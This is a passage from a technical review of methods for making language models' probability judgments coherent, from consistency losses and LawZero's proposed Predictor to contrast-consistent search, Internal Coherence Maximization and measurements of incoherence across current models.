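| One ordinary question | 61.2, 80.5, 78.0 | 52.2, 74.5, 75.0 |
| Untrained, answer list without seeds | 46.0, 62.6, 50.0 | 44.0, 63.8, 57.4 |
| Untrained, answer list with five seeds | 61.2, 80.7, 78.0 | 54.0, 74.4, 73.0 |
| Trained, one seed | 62.3, 81.5, 78.0 | 51.0, 74.0, 74.0 |
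| Trained, five seeds | 62.2, 80.5, 77.0 | 52.0, 73.0, 77.0 |

The second row is evidence against the idea that a model reaches its true belief by writing a long list. Llama's lists gave the right answer to 50 per cent of the CommonsenseQA questions, but the model got 78 per cent right when asked once. The probabilities may settle simply because the model starts to copy the pattern of letters it has written. The prompt also tells the model to draw each letter independently of the earlier ones, so early drift may come from trouble following that instruction rather than from an unstable belief.

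The trained models' accuracy stays within two points of the accuracy on the ordinary question. With only 100 to 200 test questions per benchmark, differences of this size are noise. However, both rows for trained models include seed answers, and five seeds alone brought the untrained Llama up to its ordinary accuracy. There is no row for trained models without seeds, so we can't tell whether the loss preserves accuracy by itself.

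The effect on calibration depended on the model. With training and five seeds, Llama's calibration error was lower than for the ordinary question on all three benchmarks; on CommonsenseQA, for example, it fell from 0.107 to 0.067. OLMo's calibration error also fell slightly, but its average logarithmic loss rose on all three benchmarks, from 1.15 to 1.75 on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift doesn't guarantee good calibration, and acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

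### LawZero's proposed Predictor

A model that learns from its own later answers inherits any mistakes in them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Bayesian posterior as the target instead, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule. This target doesn't depend on the model's current beliefs. The Predictor, a design from Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation LawZero, would estimate the probability of statements in natural language without any preference about the effects of its answers.

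In this design, the Predictor can answer immediately, or it can estimate and combine the probabilities of intermediate statements proposed by a component called the Explainer. Suppose the Predictor immediately assigns a mathematical conjecture a probability of 0.50. The Explainer then proposes a proof sketch, to which the Predictor assigns a 0.80 probability of being sound. If the conjecture is certain given a sound proof and has a probability of 0.30 otherwise, the second method gives 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86. The rule of total probability requires the two methods to give the same probability.

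Both routes could agree on a wrong number, so the paper requires a training objective J that is zero for the Bayesian posterior and positive for every other Predictor. For example, suppose two theories have prior probabilities of 0.5 each and give the observed data probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the first theory now has a probability of 0.8. A Predictor that still gives both theories 0.5 is coherent, so a direct coherence penalty would be zero, but J must be positive.

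Bengio and colleagues require this uniqueness but don't derive it from a formula for the loss, so the assumptions it needs depend on a loss that someone still has to design. At a minimum, the prior must give positive probability to the dataset together with the condition in each query, because otherwise the posterior is undefined. J must also respond to an error on any permitted query, whereas a practical loss would check only a sample of those queries.

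Even a model that minimised the loss perfectly could be wrong about the world if the prior or the data were poor. The argument that the model becomes accurate in the long run assumes that the prior covers at least one correct causal model, and that the growing dataset becomes informative enough to determine whatever can be learned from observations. It also assumes that training converges to the posterior, which generally requires too much computation to calculate exactly.

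The data format is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people. A preparation step would turn most text into records of who claimed what. For the two authors who disagree about A, the dataset would record that one asserted A and the other denied it, and both records would be true. The Explainer must then include "A is true" as a possible explanation of these claims, which forces the Predictor to give A a probability of its own. If the claims were the only evidence, that probability would depend on the prior and on any other information the Predictor had about the authors' reliability. The paper assumes that facts will usually explain claims better than other claims do, and leaves this assumption to be tested by experiment.

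A further requirement is that training must never favour an answer because of its effects after release. One suggested structure is

J = J_past(beliefs about the past; data) + J_future(beliefs about the future; beliefs about the past, held fixed).

The second term uses beliefs about the past to train forecasts, but no gradient flows back through those beliefs, just as none flows through the fixed target in the drift loss. In a single neural network, though, the two kinds of belief share weights, so training the forecasts could still change beliefs about the past. The researchers say they haven't yet analysed whether the structure meets their formal definition of a training process that ignores consequences.

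The paper does not report training a Predictor. It suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on the objective to gather evidence, although the Predictor it proposes would not start from such a model.

### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

When a task is small enough, researchers can calculate the posterior exactly and use it to train a model. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Qiu and colleagues trained this way. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and is then told which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model isn't told how much the user cares about each.

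An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible preferences, updates it after every round and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, on this assistant's recommendations and another copy on the flights the users preferred. Both copies were trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses a differentiable loss with no term for coherence.

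Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted linear probes to estimate the models' beliefs about the user. These probes are simple functions that estimate the ideal assistant's beliefs from a model's internal activations. The researchers then used these decoded beliefs to calculate expected values and compared the resulting recommendations with the model's own.

| Measure | Trained on ideal recommendations | Trained on true choices |
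|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendations match the ideal assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Recommendations calculated from decoded beliefs match | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Model responds correctly to altered beliefs | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The explicit formula added only 0.02 for the first model, so that model was already choosing almost as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The formula added 0.09 for the second model, which apparently had information about the user that it didn't use.

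For the last row, the researchers altered the activations to resemble those for a particular preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would and stayed the same when it wouldn't. The second model scored 0.52, and chance is 0.50, so its recommendations hardly depended on the beliefs the probes had found. Transferring belief patterns from the first model raised the second model's score to 0.61. Transferring them in the other direction lowered the first model's score from 0.77 to 0.61.

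The difference is likely because the user's true choices reflect information the model can't have. In the first round, for example, the choice depends on preferences the model has no evidence about yet. The ideal recommendation depends only on what the model has seen, so it is a less noisy training signal for learning to use evidence.

The comparison favors the first model because the score measures agreement with the assistant it learned to copy, and that assistant doesn't always predict the user's choice. The probes also test for the assistant's beliefs, so they could miss a belief that a model stores in another form. Few real questions have an exact posterior that could be used to make training examples.

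Training on outcomes can have a similar side effect. In the forecasting experiment in the previous section, rewarding individual forecasts for accuracy also reduced inconsistency overall. This is mathematically plausible. If every credence is within 0.05 of the same coherent distribution, the credences for a statement and its negation must add up to between 0.90 and 1.10. But this only limits how large a violation can be, so a particular kind of violation can still grow while forecasts improve, as negation violations did in that experiment.

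### Self-consistency as a general objective

Training that rewards each answer separately leaves such gaps because it never compares answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should therefore optimise relations between answers directly. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Each reply may look reasonable on its own, and the fault shows only when the model answers the same question differently for a user with a different opinion.

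They describe many existing methods with one formula. A function φ scores a group of questions and answers, for instance with 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and training maximises its expected value over the model's sampled answers. φ must be chosen carefully because it can penalise correct answers. For facts, they propose that contradictory statements should receive contradictory answers. This rule would penalise a model for correctly answering "false" to both "an albatross is a fish" and "an albatross is a plant", which contradict each other.

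Because the formula samples each answer separately, it also pushes models towards certainty, as semantic loss does. A coherent but uncertain model sometimes contradicts itself by chance, and it could raise its score to 0 by becoming certain of either answer, right or wrong.

Pres and colleagues say developers should combine φ with a pointwise loss, which scores individual answers, "to prevent trivial solutions". They list three ways to do this: impose consistency as a strict constraint, add it to the loss as a weighted term, or move the model towards the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint.

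The pointwise loss can use correct answers, like Dragonevskiy's anchor, or penalise distance from an earlier version of the model. The second option needs no labels and makes collapse less likely, but it preserves the earlier version's mistakes. The paper cites an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

Like the betting penalty, φ can be a differentiable loss for yes-or-no answers, but for written text it usually has to be a reward.

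### Matching descriptions to behaviour

Some of the same researchers tested a reward of this kind in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour. Training can change the descriptions, the behaviour or both.

In their first task, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the bias. For 40 of the others, the researchers then rewarded it for stating a bias under which its own simulated flips were likely. The model never saw the true biases of these 40 coins, but its statements came much closer to them. R² rose from −0.40 to 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and a negative value means the statements are less accurate than always guessing the average. On the remaining ten coins, whose biases the model was not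 trained to state in either stage, R² reached 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90.

Here, consistency did make the model more accurate. It had learned the true biases from examples, so its simulated flips already reflected them, and the reward trained its stated biases to match those flips. The reward also avoids the pressure towards certainty, because the model states a probability and the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. Using the same score to train the flips instead would have favoured producing only heads for any coin with a stated bias above 0.5.

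The second task concerned rules for handling harmful requests, and the model itself judged whether a reply followed the stated rule. After training on the descriptions, another model could predict refusals from the rules 92 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent. Training the behaviour instead reduced the failure rate on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. The reward measures only whether a reply fits the rule, so this improvement depended on the model having stated cautious rules to begin with. If the rules had permitted harmful replies, the same training would have rewarded them.

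## Searching for truth by consistency alone

In the coin experiment, rewarding consistency made a model's statements more accurate because the model had already learned the true biases in another form. The same could happen with facts about the world. A model might represent internally that an albatross is a bird and still answer "no" when asked if it is one, perhaps because it is imitating a text full of mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find such internal representations of truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

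### A probe trained on negation

As it processes a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers for each token, known as the token's hidden state. CCS leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small probe on these states:

1. Each question becomes a contrast pair, such as "Is an albatross a bird? Yes" (x⁺) and "Is an albatross a bird? No" (x⁻).
2. The model processes both texts, and the method records the hidden state of the last token in each.
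3. The method subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the final word.
4. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state and converts it into a value p between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the loss.

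The loss for one pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

| p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first term is the squared direct penalty for negation, which is zero if the probe outputs 0.5 everywhere. The second term excludes that solution because it is zero only if at least one of the two values is zero. On its own, the second term would also be zero if both values were 0, but the first term rules this out. Their sum is zero only when the probe assigns probability 1 to one answer and 0 to the other. Like semantic loss, CCS therefore penalises justified uncertainty.

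The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS can't distinguish the right answers from their exact opposites, and neither can any other penalty built only from negation pairs. Burns and colleagues therefore scored the probe on each test set under both interpretations of its output and reported the higher accuracy. Choosing the higher one uses a small amount of label information. A probe that guessed at random on 400 questions would average about 52 per cent under this procedure, rather than 50.

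The paper also describes a way to tell which group is false without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is the false one. This works only if the model represents the truth of such combinations.

### What the probe found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, inference between sentences and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the other five. "Ordinary answers" are the models' own predictions, with a threshold that assigns half of the questions to each answer. The last row is for a probe trained on correct labels.

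| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Two-cluster search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Probe with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

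CCS was 4 points more accurate than the ordinary answers on average, but without T5 the gain would be just under 2 points. CCS was also far less accurate than the probe trained with labels, so the hidden states held much information about the right answers that minimizing the consistency loss didn't recover.

The best evidence that CCS found something related to truth is that its probes worked on new tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained separately on each one. A probe that had learned a quirk of the reviews shouldn't be able to detect whether one sentence follows from another.

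A second test put absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's ordinary answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. The strange text itself may have caused the drop, because Burns and colleagues found similar effects with correct answers in the prefix. That makes the result less clear as evidence that a model's knowledge survives when its outputs are wrong. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, when it used hidden states from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer. Most of the other models lost little accuracy with the prefix.

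### Similar accuracy without the consistency loss

The third and fourth rows of the table come from two simpler methods that Burns and colleagues also tested. Both methods start by subtracting each "No" state from the matching "Yes" state. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and the other method looks for a direction that splits them into two clusters.

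*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by Emmons that these methods are 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. The averages in the table give slightly higher ratios, 98 and 99 per cent. A coin flip would reach 70 per cent by the same measure, so gains over chance are more informative. The simpler methods gain 20.1 and 20.2 points over chance and CCS gains 21.2, so they provide about 95 per cent of its benefit. Most of that benefit seems to come from the contrast pairs, and little from the new loss.

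However, PCA isn't free of consistency. Suppose a direction gives the two texts in a pair the scores u and v. The averages of u and v are both zero after step 3, so the variance of their difference is

E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the third adds to the variance when the two texts get scores of opposite sign. PCA therefore also favours confident answers, and opposite answers to opposite texts. This may explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS agree on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

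### Arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, with a value of 1 or 0. A probe that gives h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

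For example, h could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. The probe would then answer "yes" to "Is an albatross a bird?" and "Is a salmon a bird?" and "no" to "Is a tulip a bird?", and its loss would still be perfect.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any classification of the questions, we can replace p with 1 − p in every pair where the probe and the classification disagree. The new probe produces the chosen classification and has the same loss. The proof uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low values. Under the original loss, a probe that gives 0.4 to every text scores 0.20, but one that gives 0.5 to every text scores 0.25.

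The theorems extend the earlier list of degenerate solutions to probes, but they prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express these solutions, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and used 50 random starting points for each method.

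In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and PCA and a standard clustering method also separated them by word instead of sentiment.

A more realistic version inserted a character's opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. However, the prompt also stated that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, and it ended with "What do you think? I think it is", followed by the label, so agreeing with Alice was arguably the correct way to complete the text. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only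 when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't state an opinion about the text to be classified. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did relatively well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer, so the consistency loss did worse than these simpler methods here.

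Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt asked for a literal reading of each question. Someone without labels would have no principled way to choose that prompt over another.

### Did the banana probes have a low loss?

Some readers doubted the explanation of the banana result. Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same value. Its loss is 2 when the word is present and 1 when it is absent, which is much worse than the loss of a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text.

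The researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the added word and the label. The table shows its values.

| Added word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The values are opposite within each pair, as the loss requires, and their pattern reveals the added word. A linear probe can't compute this combination from separate signals for the word and the label, so the model must already represent it in a direction of its own. This surprised the readers, since the model has no obvious use for such a direction. The researchers said they had seen such directions in visualisations they left out of the paper. One sceptic then ran separate tests to refute the idea and came to agree with it.

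The combination has a more natural meaning in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, where it indicates whether the label matches the word in her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit a probe that only compares the two words. The experiment therefore shows that CCS can find a feature other than truth, but it doesn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

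Burns has argued that even if several features resemble truth, there should be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model can predict internet text more easily if it represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. All of these sets of beliefs could be consistent under negation, and adding further logical rules might not separate them from the model's own. The argument is plausible but has little direct support. The researchers looked for a natural example using mistaken beliefs linked to a political position, but found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

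### Polarity-aware probing

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS to measure consistency and don't aim to make the probe more accurate. They pair a harmful statement about a group of people with a safe statement that opposes it, and follow each with "Yes" and with "No". This gives four texts per pair. Their contradiction index is

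p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No),

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other.

Neither measure shows which of the two statements the probe accepts, so the problem of swapped truth values remains. In the paper's illustration, a probe that clearly favours the safe statement has an index of 0.17, and one that clearly favours the harmful statement has an index of 0.20. The second measure is also nearly the same for both, at 0.001 and 0.003.

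As a useful control, the study replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contain "not", so the word alone is little help in telling them apart. In the larger models, with two to nine billion parameters, the replacement changed the two measures by 0.27 and 0.32 on average. Switching between direct negations and freely worded opposites changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes evidently responded to how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

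This is weaker evidence about belief, because a harmful statement isn't the same as a false one. A probe that sorted sentences by how hostile they sound could also pass. The probes also separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy in only 28 per cent of the layers tested in the larger models, and 1.6 per cent in the smaller ones. In the accurate layers of the larger models, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 of a probe that gives 0.5 to every text.

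### From a probe to a whole model

A coherence penalty changes the model, whereas CCS only trains a probe on the model's activations. The theorems apply to both, because they are about the loss rather than the probe, and a whole model can express far more classifications than a linear probe.

The successes of CCS don't carry over as easily to coherence penalties. A linear probe can only choose among directions that already exist in the hidden states, and pretraining may have made a direction related to truth one of the most prominent. Training every weight can create new patterns of answers, which is how some of Dragonevskiy's models collapsed into consistent answers unrelated to the facts. An accurate probe also shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that a penalty on the model's answers would make the model use that information when it answers.

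The failure rates of probes are also a poor guide to how often a penalty will fail, because a probe starts from random weights, like the digit networks described earlier, whereas a penalty starts from the model's existing answers. Probes can show that consistency doesn't identify truth, but we need training runs to measure how often a penalty moves a model toward false answers.

### Searching over labels

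Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that features other than truth can satisfy logical consistency. Burns is one of the paper's co-authors. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), adds a second requirement. It assigns a label to every item in a dataset D and searches for the labels with the highest score,

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

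P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each item, a pretrained model reads all the other items with their labels and assigns a probability to this item's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D), usually starting at 50.

The items in one of the paper's examples are "lying is more harmless than honesty", the reverse claim, and a similar pair comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The table gives scores for three sets of labels, calculated from invented probabilities. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

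| Labels | Probability of each label | α × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| The reverse | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| "True" for every item | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first two rows show how ICM can avoid swapped truth values. The words "true" and "false" keep their meaning from pretraining, so the model assigns lower probability to reversed labels. The CCS loss does not connect a high output to the word "true".

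The third row gives every item the same label and still gets the best score, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item, preferably one with a logical link to items that already have labels, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable.
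3. If two labels contradict each other, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the new labels if they raise the total score. If they lower it, it accepts them with a probability that falls with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

The search takes two to four steps per item and uses no gradients. The resulting labels serve as examples in a prompt or as data for ordinary fine-tuning.

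The logical rules mattered much more for some tasks than for others. When the model compared two replies from the Alpaca dataset, the search without the rules almost always gave every comparison the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA. The only rule for that dataset was that two different answers to a question can't both be true, and labeling every answer "false" satisfies it. So mutual predictability must have helped to prevent that outcome, and Wen and colleagues regard it as the main reason for their results.

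### Results and stated failures

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 models trained on different labels, with the best CCS probe for comparison. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct (GSM8K), whether answers are true (TruthfulQA), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote.

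| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Blog posts | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each comes from a single human annotator. ICM came within about one point of the correct labels and did better than the annotators' labels on Alpaca. It also beat CCS by a wide margin, but CCS trains only a linear probe, so mutual predictability may not explain the whole gap.

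Even when all of the initial labels were wrong, the search's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. In another test, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until these were only as accurate as ICM's. Models learned less from the corrupted labels than from ICM's, and the researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are probably systematic, and fine-tuning on them could strengthen mistakes that the model already makes.

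Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 comparisons without human help, used them to train a reward model (a model that scores replies), and used that model for reinforcement learning. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored the assistant as high on average as one trained with human labels. It scored the assistant higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

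ICM did less well when the reward models themselves were compared. For Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 examples, human labels gave better average results. On two difficult test sets, the reward model trained on human labels reached an accuracy of 0.66, while most of the others were close to chance.

ICM also fails when the model has no suitable concept to find. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the poem labeled as better in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had no reason to associate the sun with good poetry, so searching for consistent labels could not reveal that preference.

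*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why methods like ICM can work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a model assigns to a whole set of its behaviours, which is different from obeying the rules of probability. The method favours sets of answers to which the pretrained model assigns high probability. The paper calls the full process semi-supervised because the search uses no labels but depends on what the model learned from human text in pretraining.

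That text contains opinions as well as facts, and the same search can recover either. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how particular groups answer survey questions. With Llama-3.1-70B, ICM's labels were as useful as the groups' real answers, with accuracy of 71.7 against 71.2 per cent on one dataset and 81.9 against 81.0 on another. Accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. The successes support Farquhar and colleagues' warning that consistency can lead to someone else's beliefs. Finding those beliefs was the goal in this study, but a user looking for facts could get them by accident.

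*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested label-free methods on less favourable datasets. Some contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth, some had many more examples of one label than of the other, and some included questions the model couldn't answer. All the existing methods it evaluated did significantly worse than on datasets without these problems. Burns and colleagues had used labels to balance their datasets, which someone with no labels couldn't do. Combining several unsupervised predictors sometimes helped, as did mixing unsupervised methods with training on easy labelled examples, but neither overcame the problems reliably.

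## Does coherence go with accuracy in existing models?

Most language models were trained without a coherence penalty, yet some are far more coherent than others, and the more coherent ones tend to be more accurate. This correlation gives some reason to hope that a penalty would make models more truthful, but part of it follows mathematically from how coherence and accuracy are defined, and much of the rest may come from general ability, which improves both.

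### How coherent the models are

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths repeatedly asked models for the probability of the same event. The answers varied most for middling probabilities, as people's answers do. They drew a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few cases and then adjust the estimate towards 0.5. Suppose someone imagines ten days and it rains on six of them, three windy and three calm. Adding one "yes" and one "no" to each count gives 7/12 = 0.58 for rain and 4/12 = 0.33 each for windy rain and calm rain. The estimates for windy and calm rain sum to 0.67, but they should sum to the estimate for rain, 0.58, because together they cover the same days.

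Potash tested seven models from 2026 on the rule of total probability, which LawZero's proposed training objective is meant to enforce. In one example, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's past record whether it is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

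The model answers each of these questions in a separate conversation. Potash then compares its direct answer about the plant with the probability implied by its other answers. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the direct answer is 0.45 but the other answers imply 0.30, the residual is −0.20 − (−0.85) = 0.65. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

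The table gives average sizes in log-odds, except in the last column, which gives the rank correlation within each model between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer.

| Model | Residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
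| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The third and fourth columns separate instability across wordings from consistent bias. Potash asked some questions in three wordings. If the residuals for one item are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model is unstable but has no consistent bias on that item, whereas if all three are 0.3, the incoherence persists across wordings. The calculation averages the three residuals and subtracts the noise remaining in that average, which is a third of the variance between wordings.

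Gemini and GLM have the same average residual and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice as large. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more. The estimates come from only 83 cases, and the 95 per cent interval for the persistent residual excludes zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when the prompt stated every probability and the task was a simple calculation, with average residuals of at most 0.055. Average residuals were largest, from 0.16 for GPT to 0.80 for Haiku, when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the question combined several linked claims. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be too high relative to their other answers, and Gemini's tended to be too low. A single human-like habit, such as shifting answers towards 0.5, would be unlikely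 to produce opposite biases on the same items, so Potash suspects that differences in training caused them.

### What makes the same model less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form. One model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. If bets are priced at these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a bet on each of the two narrower ranges and sells a third of a bet on the combined range gains 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

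Across 15 models and 100 such forecasting tasks, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By the duality result for the betting penalty, making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require moving at least one credence per task by about 0.20 on average.

Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions had richer logical relations, even with the same number of questions. They compared "linked" lists, in which the joint events add up to one of the single-stock events, with "dispersed" lists, in which they don't. Linking raised the profit by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for two days. Some increase is expected, because the linked lists contain one more equation that the answers can violate.

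Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of these remarks made the answers significantly less coherent, and some increased the profit by an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from saying that the user was optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. A coherent forecaster could treat a user's hunch as weak evidence, but would then adjust all 14 answers together. Chance variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

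When the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about future events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had violations in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, but the first answer may still be wrong.

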